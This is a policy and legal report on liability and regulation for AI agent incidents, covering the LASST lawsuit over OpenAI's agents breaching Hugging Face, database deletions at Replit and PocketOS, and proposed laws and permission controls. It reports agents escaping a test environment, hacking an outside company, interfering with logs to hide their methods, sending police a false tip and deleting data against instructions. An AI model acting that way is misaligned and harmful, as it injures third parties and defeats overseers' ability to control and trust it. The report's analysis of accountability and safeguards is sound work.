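The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving an intent to hack. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Some experts Johnson interviewed think the FTC could treat an agent's break-in as an unfair practice. In the database case, a deception claim is more promising, for example if the seller advertised a safeguard that did not work.

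Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Trump called the voluntary commitments that AI companies signed at the White House "morally binding". A company that publicly promises controls and audits but does not carry them out could face a deception claim, though the commitments do not create a duty to victims.

Only the FTC can enforce the federal law, so victims have to wait for it to act. Many states have similar laws, and private plaintiffs can sue under some of them.

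| Route | The user's own database | A stranger's system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-crime law | Usually fails: the user gave access, and nobody intended the deletion | The access is unauthorised, but a person's knowledge is hard to prove |
| Contract | Available, but the terms often limit the damages | Fails: the victim has no contract |
| Negligence | Uncertain: the loss is financial and the user may be partly at fault | Probably the best claim for damages, if the court allows financial losses |
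| Product liability | Usually fails for a company's data | Usually fails without injury or damage to property |
| Unfair-practices law | A regulator can act, for example if the seller misdescribed its safeguards | A regulator can act, and some states allow private suits |

### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint in detail. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing others to access them, without permission. It also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant".

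That law lets the owner of a computer sue, so Hugging Face could use it directly. LASST had to rely instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a plaintiff to challenge a business practice that breaks another law. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said his group acted because Hugging Face was not acting, for what he called "structural reasons".

The plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to explain the breach to regulators, civil society and the public. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that staff time can count as such a loss if an organisation spends it responding to a threat to its existing mission, and not on preparing a lawsuit. OpenAI could argue that briefing people on AI incidents is LASST's normal work.

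The other hurdle is proving knowledge. In *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, Lotz (2026) reports that LASST alleges employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". OpenAI had switched off software that normally stops its models from attempting high-risk hacking and given the agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

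The dates in the complaint may be LASST's best evidence. According to the complaint, the agents first used a flaw in an internal software tool to reach the internet by May 26, and took control of the tool on June 26. OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on July 5 and resumed the evaluations on July 7. The agents attacked Hugging Face on July 10 and 11. If OpenAI's staff understood by July 5 what the agents had done, resuming the evaluations two days later would support the claim of willful blindness. If they thought they had dealt with an ordinary fault, resuming them would look more like carelessness.

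In a later lawsuit, filed in November, four nonprofits whose lawyers include Whitmer sued OpenAI and four other developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI did not discover the breach until days after it happened, which helps OpenAI argue that it lacked actual knowledge at the time.

LASST also quotes reasoning in which some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". An agent wrote this while working, so it is better evidence than the apology Crane's agent produced after the deletion. But it does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing, and the law has no settled rule for attributing a model's reasoning to the company that runs it.

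#### California's rule on autonomous AI

LASST relies on AB 316, a California law that took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

AB 316 prevents OpenAI from arguing in its defense that its agents caused the harm autonomously. It probably does not settle whether OpenAI acted knowingly, because LASST must prove knowledge as part of its claim. OpenAI can argue that no employee knew of the access, and that argument does not rely on the agents' autonomy. The rule also concerns harm to the plaintiff, which here is LASST's staff time, not the damage to Hugging Face.

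#### What a victory would achieve

LASST is asking for court orders rather than damages. One order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, either itself or through its agents. It might not cover another breach that nobody at OpenAI knew about. LASST also wants an order against unfair practices that threaten serious public harm. This could do more, because a court might require changes to how OpenAI tests its agents. Whitmer told Lotz he hopes an injunction would push the whole industry to change its development processes.

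OpenAI says the lawsuit is "completely without merit". Nobody had reported a ruling by early December 2026. Florida's attorney general is also suing OpenAI and asked a court on September 28 to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight.

### Is existing law enough?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Liability has an advantage over detailed rules because no regulator has to decide in advance which permissions each agent should have. A company can choose its own precautions and pay damages if they prove inadequate.

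Ohm agrees that existing law can do a lot. He told the Senate hearing that courts have adapted old principles of liability to new situations for centuries, and he listed negligence, product liability and unfair-practices law as possible routes. But he told Liu he would prefer clearer legislation to "a lot of confusing case law". LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting people sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent carries out a cyberattack. Ohm also wants strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, for serious injuries and deaths. Liu adds damage to critical infrastructure.

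Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, said agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Crimes usually require intent, and negligence requires carelessness. If a developer took every reasonable precaution and its agent still caused harm, the developer may be neither criminally liable nor negligent.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip during testing. This is the kind of act Weil has in mind. A person who knowingly gives the police false information commits a crime, but nobody at Anthropic seems to have intended the tip. The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded by telling AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. It warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but the warning does not entitle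 victims to compensation.

Bessent's principle is also stricter than the existing American law he defends. Under that law, creators are often liable only if a victim can prove fault, and sometimes they aren't liable for financial losses even then. Taken literally, both his principle and Senator Josh Hawley's version, "if you break it, you pay for it", support strict liability, which would require new legislation for many of these cases.

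### What the new and proposed laws would change

#### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced this Senate bill around the time of the September hearing, and it is not law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on October 1 that the senators had introduced it, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to.

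The bill would amend the CFAA. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, summarises its two main tests:

- an operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent recklessly cause hacking damage or loss
- a developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place

Both could face criminal penalties as well as civil claims, and state attorneys general could bring cases alongside the federal government. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

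The developer's test would make a case like Hugging Face much easier. OpenAI knew its models had some hacking skills because it was measuring them, so the dispute would be about its safeguards. The bill would do less for a company whose own agent deleted its database, because the deletion is not obviously hacking. A developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable, so the bill would leave part of Weil's gap open.

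Business losses would probably count, because the bill builds on the CFAA, which defines "loss" to include revenue lost during an interruption and the cost of restoring data.

#### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on October 7, according to Targeted News Service. It would hold developers responsible for harm their agents cause even if the developers took reasonable care, the situation Weil describes. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* says the aim is to make it easier for victims to sue for damages.

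Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes the potential plaintiffs as third parties. That clearly includes an outsider whose system an agent breaks into. It may exclude the customer using the agent, who would then still have to rely on their contract. Public descriptions of the draft do not specify whether "harm" includes purely financial loss. If it does not, most victims of a break-in would gain little. The SAFE AI Act's draft also has a clause on developers' liability for unintended actions against third parties.

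Strict liability would make a developer responsible for risks that it cannot fully control. For example, a deployer might give an agent an administrator's password, and the agent might then damage somebody else's system. Letting the developer recover part of the damages from that deployer would be fairer.

#### AB 316

California's law, AB 316, is already in force, but it creates no new right to sue. The plaintiff still has to establish negligence or another claim, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. The law covers any kind of harm, so it can help a business that lost money if the underlying claim allows recovery for financial loss. The Senate draft that Stan describes would override state AI laws and could override this one too.

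#### The EU Product Liability Directive

Member states must write the revised directive, Directive 2024/2853, into their national law. The new rules cover products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and the previous directive still covers older products. The new rules expressly treat software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if nobody proves it was careless, and it cannot exclude that liability in its terms. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a victim in the EU can claim against an importer or representative there.

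Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage, including injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. They cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work or data they use professionally. Suppose a coding agent deletes a home folder that contains family photos and a freelance project. The folder's owner could claim for the cost of recovering the photos, but not the project. If a free backup exists, there may be no loss to claim.

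The directive would not compensate a shoe shop in Rotterdam for its deleted customer database, because the shop is a company and the data is used for professional purposes. It also would not compensate a company like Hugging Face for an intrusion. Businesses have to rely on contract law and each country's general rules on negligence. The European Commission proposed another directive to make some of those claims easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025. People whose personal data was exposed may have a separate claim under the GDPR if the company responsible broke its rules.

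| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Basis of liability | Purely financial business losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senate proposal | Lack of reasonable safeguards against hacking, for developers | Probably covered |
| CLAIM Act | House discussion draft | Harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | Unclear |
| AB 316 | Binding in California since January 1, 2026 | None of its own; it removes a defence | Covered if the underlying claim covers them |
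| Product Liability Directive | Binding on EU member states, which must apply it from December 9, 2026 | A defective product | Not covered |

### Proving what the agent did

All these claims depend on records. If an agent works under an employee's login, the seller can argue that the employee deleted the database. The seller can't argue this if the agent has its own identity, but the company still needs records showing that nobody authorised the deletion.

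Liability is harder to assign when several agents work together. In the credit application system that Guda and colleagues built, one agent could retrieve documents, another interpret them and a third assemble the result. American credit law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. None of the agent frameworks they used produced a good enough record on its own, so the researchers had to record the messages between agents. An outdated policy left in the document store also made the system demand unnecessary checks. Without a record of which policy an agent had read, a court might blame the model for the company's filing mistake.

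Records are also weak evidence if an agent could have altered them. The agents in OpenAI's evaluation tried to interfere with logs to hide how they had completed their tasks.

The defendant often holds the most useful records. Much of LASST's complaint relies on technical reports that OpenAI and the nonprofit METR published on August 26, and other companies may therefore decide to publish less. The EU directive reduces the incentive to withhold information. If a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

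### Would liability alone make companies restrict permissions?

In theory, a company will take a precaution if it costs less than the damages the company expects to avoid. Suppose a hosting company could offer narrower tokens for $3,000 a year, and that this would reduce the yearly chance of a $200,000 accident by two percentage points:

0.02 × $200,000 = $4,000

The narrower tokens cost $3,000 and prevent $4,000 of expected harm, so they are worthwhile for society. The company recovers that cost only if it would otherwise expect to pay at least three quarters of the victims' losses. If its contracts and the economic-loss rule reduce its share to a tenth, its expected saving is $400, and liability gives it no reason to spend the $3,000.

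Many companies would fall well short of three quarters. Some victims never learn that an agent altered their data, and others lack the records to prove it. A victim may also have business reasons not to sue. In the worst cases, the damage could exceed everything the company owns, so the threat of liability would not fully deter the company.

The PocketOS case raises another doubt about liability. Crane already had a strong reason to limit the token, since a deletion would hurt his own business, but he failed to do so because he didn't know how powerful it was. Liability cannot make customers guard against a danger they don't know about. It may work better on providers and hosting companies, which set the defaults and see the same accident happen to many customers.

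Railway's behaviour is consistent with that but does not prove it. Despite the earlier customer's report, the company made API deletions reversible only after PocketOS's loss became public, and it did so without a court order. Crane had contacted lawyers, so the threat of a lawsuit may have played a part, but bad publicity and the fear of losing customers could explain the change equally well.

Companies could also respond to liability without reducing their agents' access. An agent's seller might ask the customer to approve every action, then blame the customer when something goes wrong. Anthropic's finding that professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw would help rebut that defence. A developer that fears the Hawley–Murphy bill might train its models to refuse hacking tasks, which would help strangers but would not limit the credentials that customers give their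 agents.

Specific rules could make liability more effective. If a law required hosting companies to delay permanent deletions by 48 hours, a customer whose data was deleted without that delay would not have to argue about what a careful company would have done. American courts often treat the breach of a safety law as strong evidence of negligence, and under the EU directive a product is presumed defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The customer would still need a claim that covers business losses, and the directive does not provide one.

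## Do incidents cause new rules for agents?

Incidents have drawn lawmakers' attention to AI agents, but they explain only part of what the new rules and proposals contain. Singapore, China and NIST had published their documents on agents before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. A version of the AI Kill Switch Act was also printed eight days before the disclosure, although its sponsors presented the act as a response to the breach. The breach seems to have helped older proposals more than it inspired new ones, although a few later bills closely match what happened.

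### Focusing events and policy windows

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that draws public and political attention to a problem. In the 1997 political science book *After Disaster*, Birkland examined the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. By his definition, the event must also be rare, affect a particular place or group, and become known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. An event that does little damage can still qualify if it reveals a greater danger.

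Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field. Interest groups then often try to expand or contain the issue. After an oil spill, for example, environmental groups may demand new rules for all tankers, while the oil company may blame one captain.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives more weight to what existed before the event. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain, Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams: problems, policies and politics. Specialists and campaigners develop solutions in the policy stream, often for years. A policy window is a brief opportunity to attach one of those solutions to a problem that people suddenly care about, while politicians are willing to act. Kingdon called the people who wait for these windows and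 try to use them policy entrepreneurs, though many windows close before anyone succeeds.

The two accounts overlap, and *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* traces the idea of focusing events back to Kingdon. In their simplest forms, though, they lead to different expectations:

| | Focusing event | Policy window |
|---|---|---|
| When do people write the rule? | After the event, which reveals the problem | Often before the event, which improves the rule's chances |
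| What does the rule contain? | Measures against the failure that the event revealed | A solution that its supporters already wanted, which may fit the event badly |
| What can stop it? | Groups that contain the issue, or fading attention | A lack of political support before the window closes |

Governments can also make rules without any incident, simply because they expect a technology to spread.

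### What the dates show

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 22 | Singapore launches its framework for agents |
| February | NIST starts its AI Agent Standards Initiative |
| April 24 | An agent deletes PocketOS's production database |
| May 8 | Three Chinese agencies issue their Opinions on agents |
| May | British MPs propose a power to shut down AI systems and data centres |
| June 29 | Senator Warner releases his draft AI AGENT Act |
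| July 10–11 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 13 | Print date of the Kill Switch Act's text |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the breach |
| July 23 | Representatives Lieu and Moran introduce the Kill Switch Act |
| July 24 | The EU publishes the regulation that delays its high-risk rules |

Singapore's framework and NIST's initiative came before both the PocketOS deletion and the breach. Replit's deletion of July 2025 could have influenced them, but their main purpose is to help organisations adopt agents safely. China's Opinions appeared two weeks after the PocketOS deletion. That is very little time for three government bodies to agree on such a broad policy, so the timing is probably a coincidence.

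Sen. Mark Warner's draft legislation grew out of competition policy. *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) warns that large platforms could shut out competing agents, and cites no incident. It presents the draft as a successor to Warner's ACCESS Act, first introduced in 2019, which would let people appoint an outside service to manage their social media settings.

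A close match between a bill and an incident doesn't prove that the incident caused the bill. On July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed the breach, Warner announced that he was introducing the AI AGENT Act as part of a larger package. His office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) does not mention the breach, but the package also includes the Secure AI Development Act, which would require a secure environment for testing the most advanced models before deployment. OpenAI's agents had just escaped from a test, so the bill would have looked like a direct response if Warner had announced it a week later.

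#### The Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill "in light of" OpenAI's admission, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The text that Lieu's office published has a print date two days after the attack ended and eight days before the public heard of it. Somebody in Congress might have learned of the breach privately, but nobody has reported that, and two days would be very little time to write a 15-page text with rules on fines, audits and appeals.

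The U.S. House bill does not name any incident. It also excludes structured testing, which would be odd if agents escaping from a test had inspired the bill.

Older concerns explain the contents of the Kill Switch Act better than the breach does. Politico reports that Lieu also cited the White House's restrictions on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The order to withdraw Anthropic's two models came a month before the print date. In June, Moran had introduced a bill to create a federal framework for reporting AI incidents, and the Kill Switch Act also requires reporting. The breach may have led the sponsors to introduce the Act sooner, and it certainly gave them a stronger argument than they had on July 13.

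#### The European delay

The EU published its delay three days after OpenAI's disclosure. European lawmakers had been discussing the delay since the previous year, and publication was one of the last formal steps. The breach did not interrupt this nearly complete decision, but the timing is not evidence that lawmakers considered the breach and decided it was unimportant.

#### Bills written after the breach

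Focusing-event theory better explains the bills that followed. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Hawley and Murphy announced around the end of September, concerns developers' safeguards against hacking by agents, almost exactly the issue in the dispute over Hugging Face. The Stop Rogue AI Act of September 9 is a mixed case because its sponsors cited the breach, but the bill would require NIST to write standards on questions the agency had been asking since February.

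Hawley and his fellow senator Richard Blumenthal used the breach to push for their bill to create a federal programme for evaluating AI systems. In September, a year after introducing the bill, they asked congressional leaders for a vote on it. In their letter, Solender reports, they argued that recent hacking by swarms of agents had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do to computer networks.

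Public warnings also put pressure on lawmakers. Solender credits warnings by current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI with reviving several bills, including the Kill Switch Act. Those warnings were about threats to human existence and came in the week before the senators' letter, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the breach.

Political support was weaker than attention. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before its recess, which lasted until after the November election, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. On July 22, the day before the Kill Switch Act was introduced, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. Rubio was responding to foreign governments' worries about Washington's control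 over the models they use, but his request made the bill's name awkward for the administration. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a problem and several solutions but lacked the political conditions to bring them together.

Solender observes that Congress cooperates across party lines mostly after crises. His examples are the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws that Congress passed during the pandemic and in the two years after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. However, the infrastructure law did not address the attack. If the crisis helped it pass, it did so by making politicians more willing to agree on something they already wanted.

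### Britain's shutdown power

In Britain, campaigners proposed a power to shut down AI systems about two months before the breach became public. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, put the proposal forward as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update the rules that protect essential services from cyberattacks. The government began to consider new controls within two months after the breach became public.

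UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) contains the wording. A minister could receive the power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system it hosts, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that:

- something had compromised an important network or information system
- an AI system had caused or contributed to this
- the result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services

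Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order. The High Court could cancel government action against an operator or award compensation.

Seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one member of Plaid Cymru and an independent supported Sobel. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, describes in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* how it worked with him on the proposal. The group fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur because it had a solution ready before most politicians were looking for one.

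MPs did not need an agent to misbehave before proposing a "kill switch" for AI systems. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* links the amendment to concern about models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had found thousands of security flaws in software. The government had not endorsed the amendment. In a debate on June 2, Sobel based his argument on two possible threats, AI-driven cyberattacks and superintelligent AI running in British data centres. In his speech, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies* (2026), he cites no past incident involving AI.

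The amendment might not have covered the Hugging Face breach either. It applies only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, and OpenAI's test included an unreleased model. The breach would also have had to pose a catastrophic risk.

Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) dates the bill's remaining stages in the House of Commons to June 16. By early September, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, was proposing a shutdown power in the House of Lords, so the Commons had evidently not added one. He called the power a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

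By then the government had become more interested. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on September 4 that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. On October 12, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the country had to prepare for serious incidents in which agents "act beyond their instructions". In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) announced a specialist government team to respond to major incidents involving agents. A week later the government proposed its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, but would leave the details to later regulations.

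The government's amendment is closer to an opposition proposal from February than to Sobel's shutdown power. On February 5, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed that operators report new kinds of failure involving autonomous systems, even if somebody had prevented the damage (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). Most reporting laws ignore such near-misses. When an MP asked in March whether the bill dealt with these new failures involving autonomous systems, Narayan replied by describing its general rules on reporting cyber incidents (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By October the government wanted a provision specifically about AI.

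The timing of that change is consistent with the breach having contributed to it. But Narayan also cited deepfake fraud, blackmail with fake nude images and AI-enabled cyberattacks, so the breach was at most one reason among several. Both the shutdown power and the reporting provision were still only proposed amendments in October.

### Why a breach mattered more than deleted databases

Neither Replit nor PocketOS appears in the Kill Switch Act, Warner's June and July announcements, or Sobel's speech. An official may have named them in another document, but unlike the Hugging Face breach, neither case has become a standard argument for legislation. The PocketOS case did lead to a new company rule, Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, which required no law.

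The most obvious difference is who suffered the harm, though this cannot be the whole explanation. A legislator could reasonably tell Lemkin and Crane to restrict their agents' access and keep better backups, but Hugging Face was an outsider. However, the PocketOS deletion also hurt outsiders, the people who were renting cars.

The breach was also harder to dismiss. News of the deletions came from the customers, so people could question their accounts and argue about who had been careless, and both men got their data back. OpenAI itself disclosed the breach. Policymakers and the public learned of it at the same time, as in Birkland's definition, and in August OpenAI and METR published technical reports that gave reporters and senators new details to discuss. If hundreds of agents could break into a company that hosts AI models, a senator could easily imagine a larger danger, such as agents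 breaking into a bank or a power station.

It also looked like a crime, and Congress has committees, agencies and a criminal statute for hacking, so a homeland security subcommittee could hold a hearing on agents without first deciding whose responsibility they were. A deleted database looks more like an industrial accident or a dispute between a company and its supplier.

Organised groups were ready to respond to a hacking incident. Politico reports that lawmakers were already worried about the hacking abilities of advanced models, and that the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, which both campaign for safeguards, backed the Kill Switch Act from the start. Small companies that lose data to an agent have no comparable lobby. Birkland likewise attributes some of the differences between disasters to the groups active in each field.

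Two smaller incidents help separate these explanations. The gym booking agent harmed an outsider, but no lawmaker is known to have responded. The false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic disclosed in October, looked more like a crime, and the White House responded with a warning. Whether an incident resembles a crime therefore seems to matter more than the size of the loss, although officials in October were probably alert to any incident involving agents.

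### A precedent: the market access rule

Automated trading in American stock markets followed a similar sequence. In January 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates those markets, proposed what became the market access rule. Some brokers let customers' programs send orders to an exchange under the brokers' names without checking the orders first. The rule would require brokers to check every order automatically and block any that exceeded a preset financial limit or looked like a mistake. The proposal cited earlier accidents, including a burst of mistaken orders that briefly sent Google's share price plunging in September 2008.

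In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered much of the loss the same afternoon. The SEC adopted the market access rule on November 3, less than ten months after proposing it.

The market access rule did not fit the crash well. An official inquiry traced the fall largely to one very large automated sale of stock index futures, which the seller intended and made in a market the rule did not cover. The SEC's direct response to the crash was a different measure, approved by June 10, that automatically paused trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10% in five minutes. The flash crash was therefore a focusing event for the pauses and perhaps a policy window for the market access rule, though the SEC might have adopted the rule anyway.

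Brokers had to comply with the rule's main requirements from July 2011. On August 1, 2012, a faulty software update at the broker Knight Capital set off old code that sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. In October 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million in the first case it brought under the rule. The agency found that Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Similarly, a written instruction to an AI agent does not itself block an action.

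The comparison holds for the order of events, because regulators had a solution before the crisis that drew attention to it. It also holds for the kind of solution, because the market access rule puts the limit outside the trading program, with the last company that can stop an order. A payment company can similarly cap a refund agent's payments.

The comparison fails politically because the SEC's rule was easier to adopt. The SEC already had authority over brokers and could adopt the rule by a vote of its commissioners. The American bills on agents must pass the House and Senate and normally need the president's signature, and no single regulator supervises every company that uses an agent.

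Trading is also easier to limit. Exchanges keep detailed records, and every order has a price and a quantity, so a broker can block an order that is too large without knowing why somebody placed it. A hosting company, however, usually can't tell from a request to delete a database whether the customer wants the data gone. The closest match for the market access rule would be a rule on agents' payments, because a bank can check the amount and the recipient before the money moves.

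## Would permission rules and human approval have prevented these incidents?

A credential limited to the agent's task would probably have prevented the three best-known incidents, the deletions at Replit, at PocketOS and in Summer Yue's inbox. Human approval would probably have stopped two of the three, but only if somebody had read the request, and people often don't. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use those methods.

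### Five controls

The rules and guidance on agents call for, or imply, five controls. The first is a separate identity for the agent, which lets a company give the agent less access than the user has and cut the agent off without locking the user out, but doesn't block any action by itself.

A narrow, short-lived credential allows only certain actions and expires after a set time or at the end of the task. An agent that finds an expired one in a file can't use it. A long task may outlast its credential, and South points out that the agent's software then needs a way to renew the credential without widening its access.

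An approval gate enforced outside the model, in the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, still works if the model forgets an instruction. Surapani and colleagues argue for a check at every tool call instead of one broad grant of permission at the start. The gate also has to cover every route to the same result. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files or being able to misuse them. In 77 of them, the rules for the agent's built-in tools did not cover the commands it could run in a terminal, so an agent blocked from deleting a file with a built-in tool could still delete it from the terminal.

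Revoking an agent's authority during a task also has to stop actions already in the queue. Shajari proposes giving the agent's authority a version number that changes whenever the authority does. The system would then reject any queued action that carries an old number.

Backups kept on another system, behind a credential the agent does not have, make a deletion reversible but don't prevent it. A delay before permanent deletion, like the one Railway (2026) added to its API, has a similar effect.

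### The controls applied to three incidents

The table shows whether each of the first four controls would have stopped the deletion, and whether backups would have prevented a permanent loss.

| Control | Replit | PocketOS | OpenClaw inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | No: it would have shown who deleted the data, but not blocked the deletion | Unclear: it would have helped only if Railway had refused a token presented by the wrong program | No: the mailbox would still have accepted the agent's requests |
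| Narrow, short-lived credential | Yes: a credential for development could not have changed production data | Yes: a token for web addresses could not have deleted storage | Yes: read access was enough to suggest deletions |
| Approval gate outside the model | Yes: Lemkin had ordered a freeze, so any request to change data would have stood out | Unclear: Crane might also have assumed that the volume belonged to the test system | Yes: the first request would have shown Yue that the agent was not waiting |
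| Revocation during the task | No: Lemkin learned of the deletion afterwards | No: the deletion took nine seconds | Yes, for later emails: Yue was watching but could not stop the agent from her phone |
| Backups out of reach | Yes: the rollback worked | Yes: Railway's off-site copy survived | Unclear: nobody has reported whether Yue had a copy |

Narrow credentials work best because they don't depend on anyone watching. But each "yes" assumes somebody set up the control correctly, which is easier to imagine after an accident. A rule requiring least privilege would have helped Crane only if Railway had also been required to offer a token limited to web addresses.

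These controls would do less against agents that attack the limits placed on them. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents reportedly reached the internet from a test environment through a software flaw, not through access that someone had carelessly granted. Revoking access might still have helped, because LASST's complaint alleges that OpenAI took the compromised tool offline and then resumed the tests before the attack.

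### Do people read what they approve?

The main objection to human approval is that people stop reading requests if they get too many, which researchers call approval fatigue. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much.

The most direct measurement is Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands and did worse as a session went on. Many Claude Code users avoid approval requests. By August 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had at some point turned off the checks or the approval requests for terminal commands.

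*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they "often" or "very often" approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could be due to chance. Checking the finished code doesn't reveal a deleted database or a leaked password, though developers may feel it is enough.

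Developers who knew about the danger were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages are rough. Still, the results give little reason to expect warnings or training alone to make people review actions more carefully.

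#### Approval without fatigue

Fatigue is not the only reason people approve too much. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent during a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or refuse every action. They saw only 18 requests, all in plain language, and still approved 40% of the actions that went too far.

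Some of those extra actions were welcome. Thirty of the 34 people in that group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many would probably have agreed if it had asked first. But 12 of the 34 also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

People may also lack the information to make a good decision. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which the approval request did not make clear what the action would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. Fewer requests would reduce fatigue, but would not make a request to run a script easier to understand. In another 80 reports, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking.

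### An example: 400 actions a day

Suppose a coding agent takes 400 actions a day, 4 of which can't be undone, and a person needs 30 seconds to check any action properly.

Approving every action: 400 × 30 seconds = 200 minutes a day

Approving only irreversible actions: 4 × 30 seconds = 2 minutes a day

Checking every action would take more than three hours, and few people would stay attentive for that long. A reviewer could easily check four actions, but the system would have to identify which four need checking.

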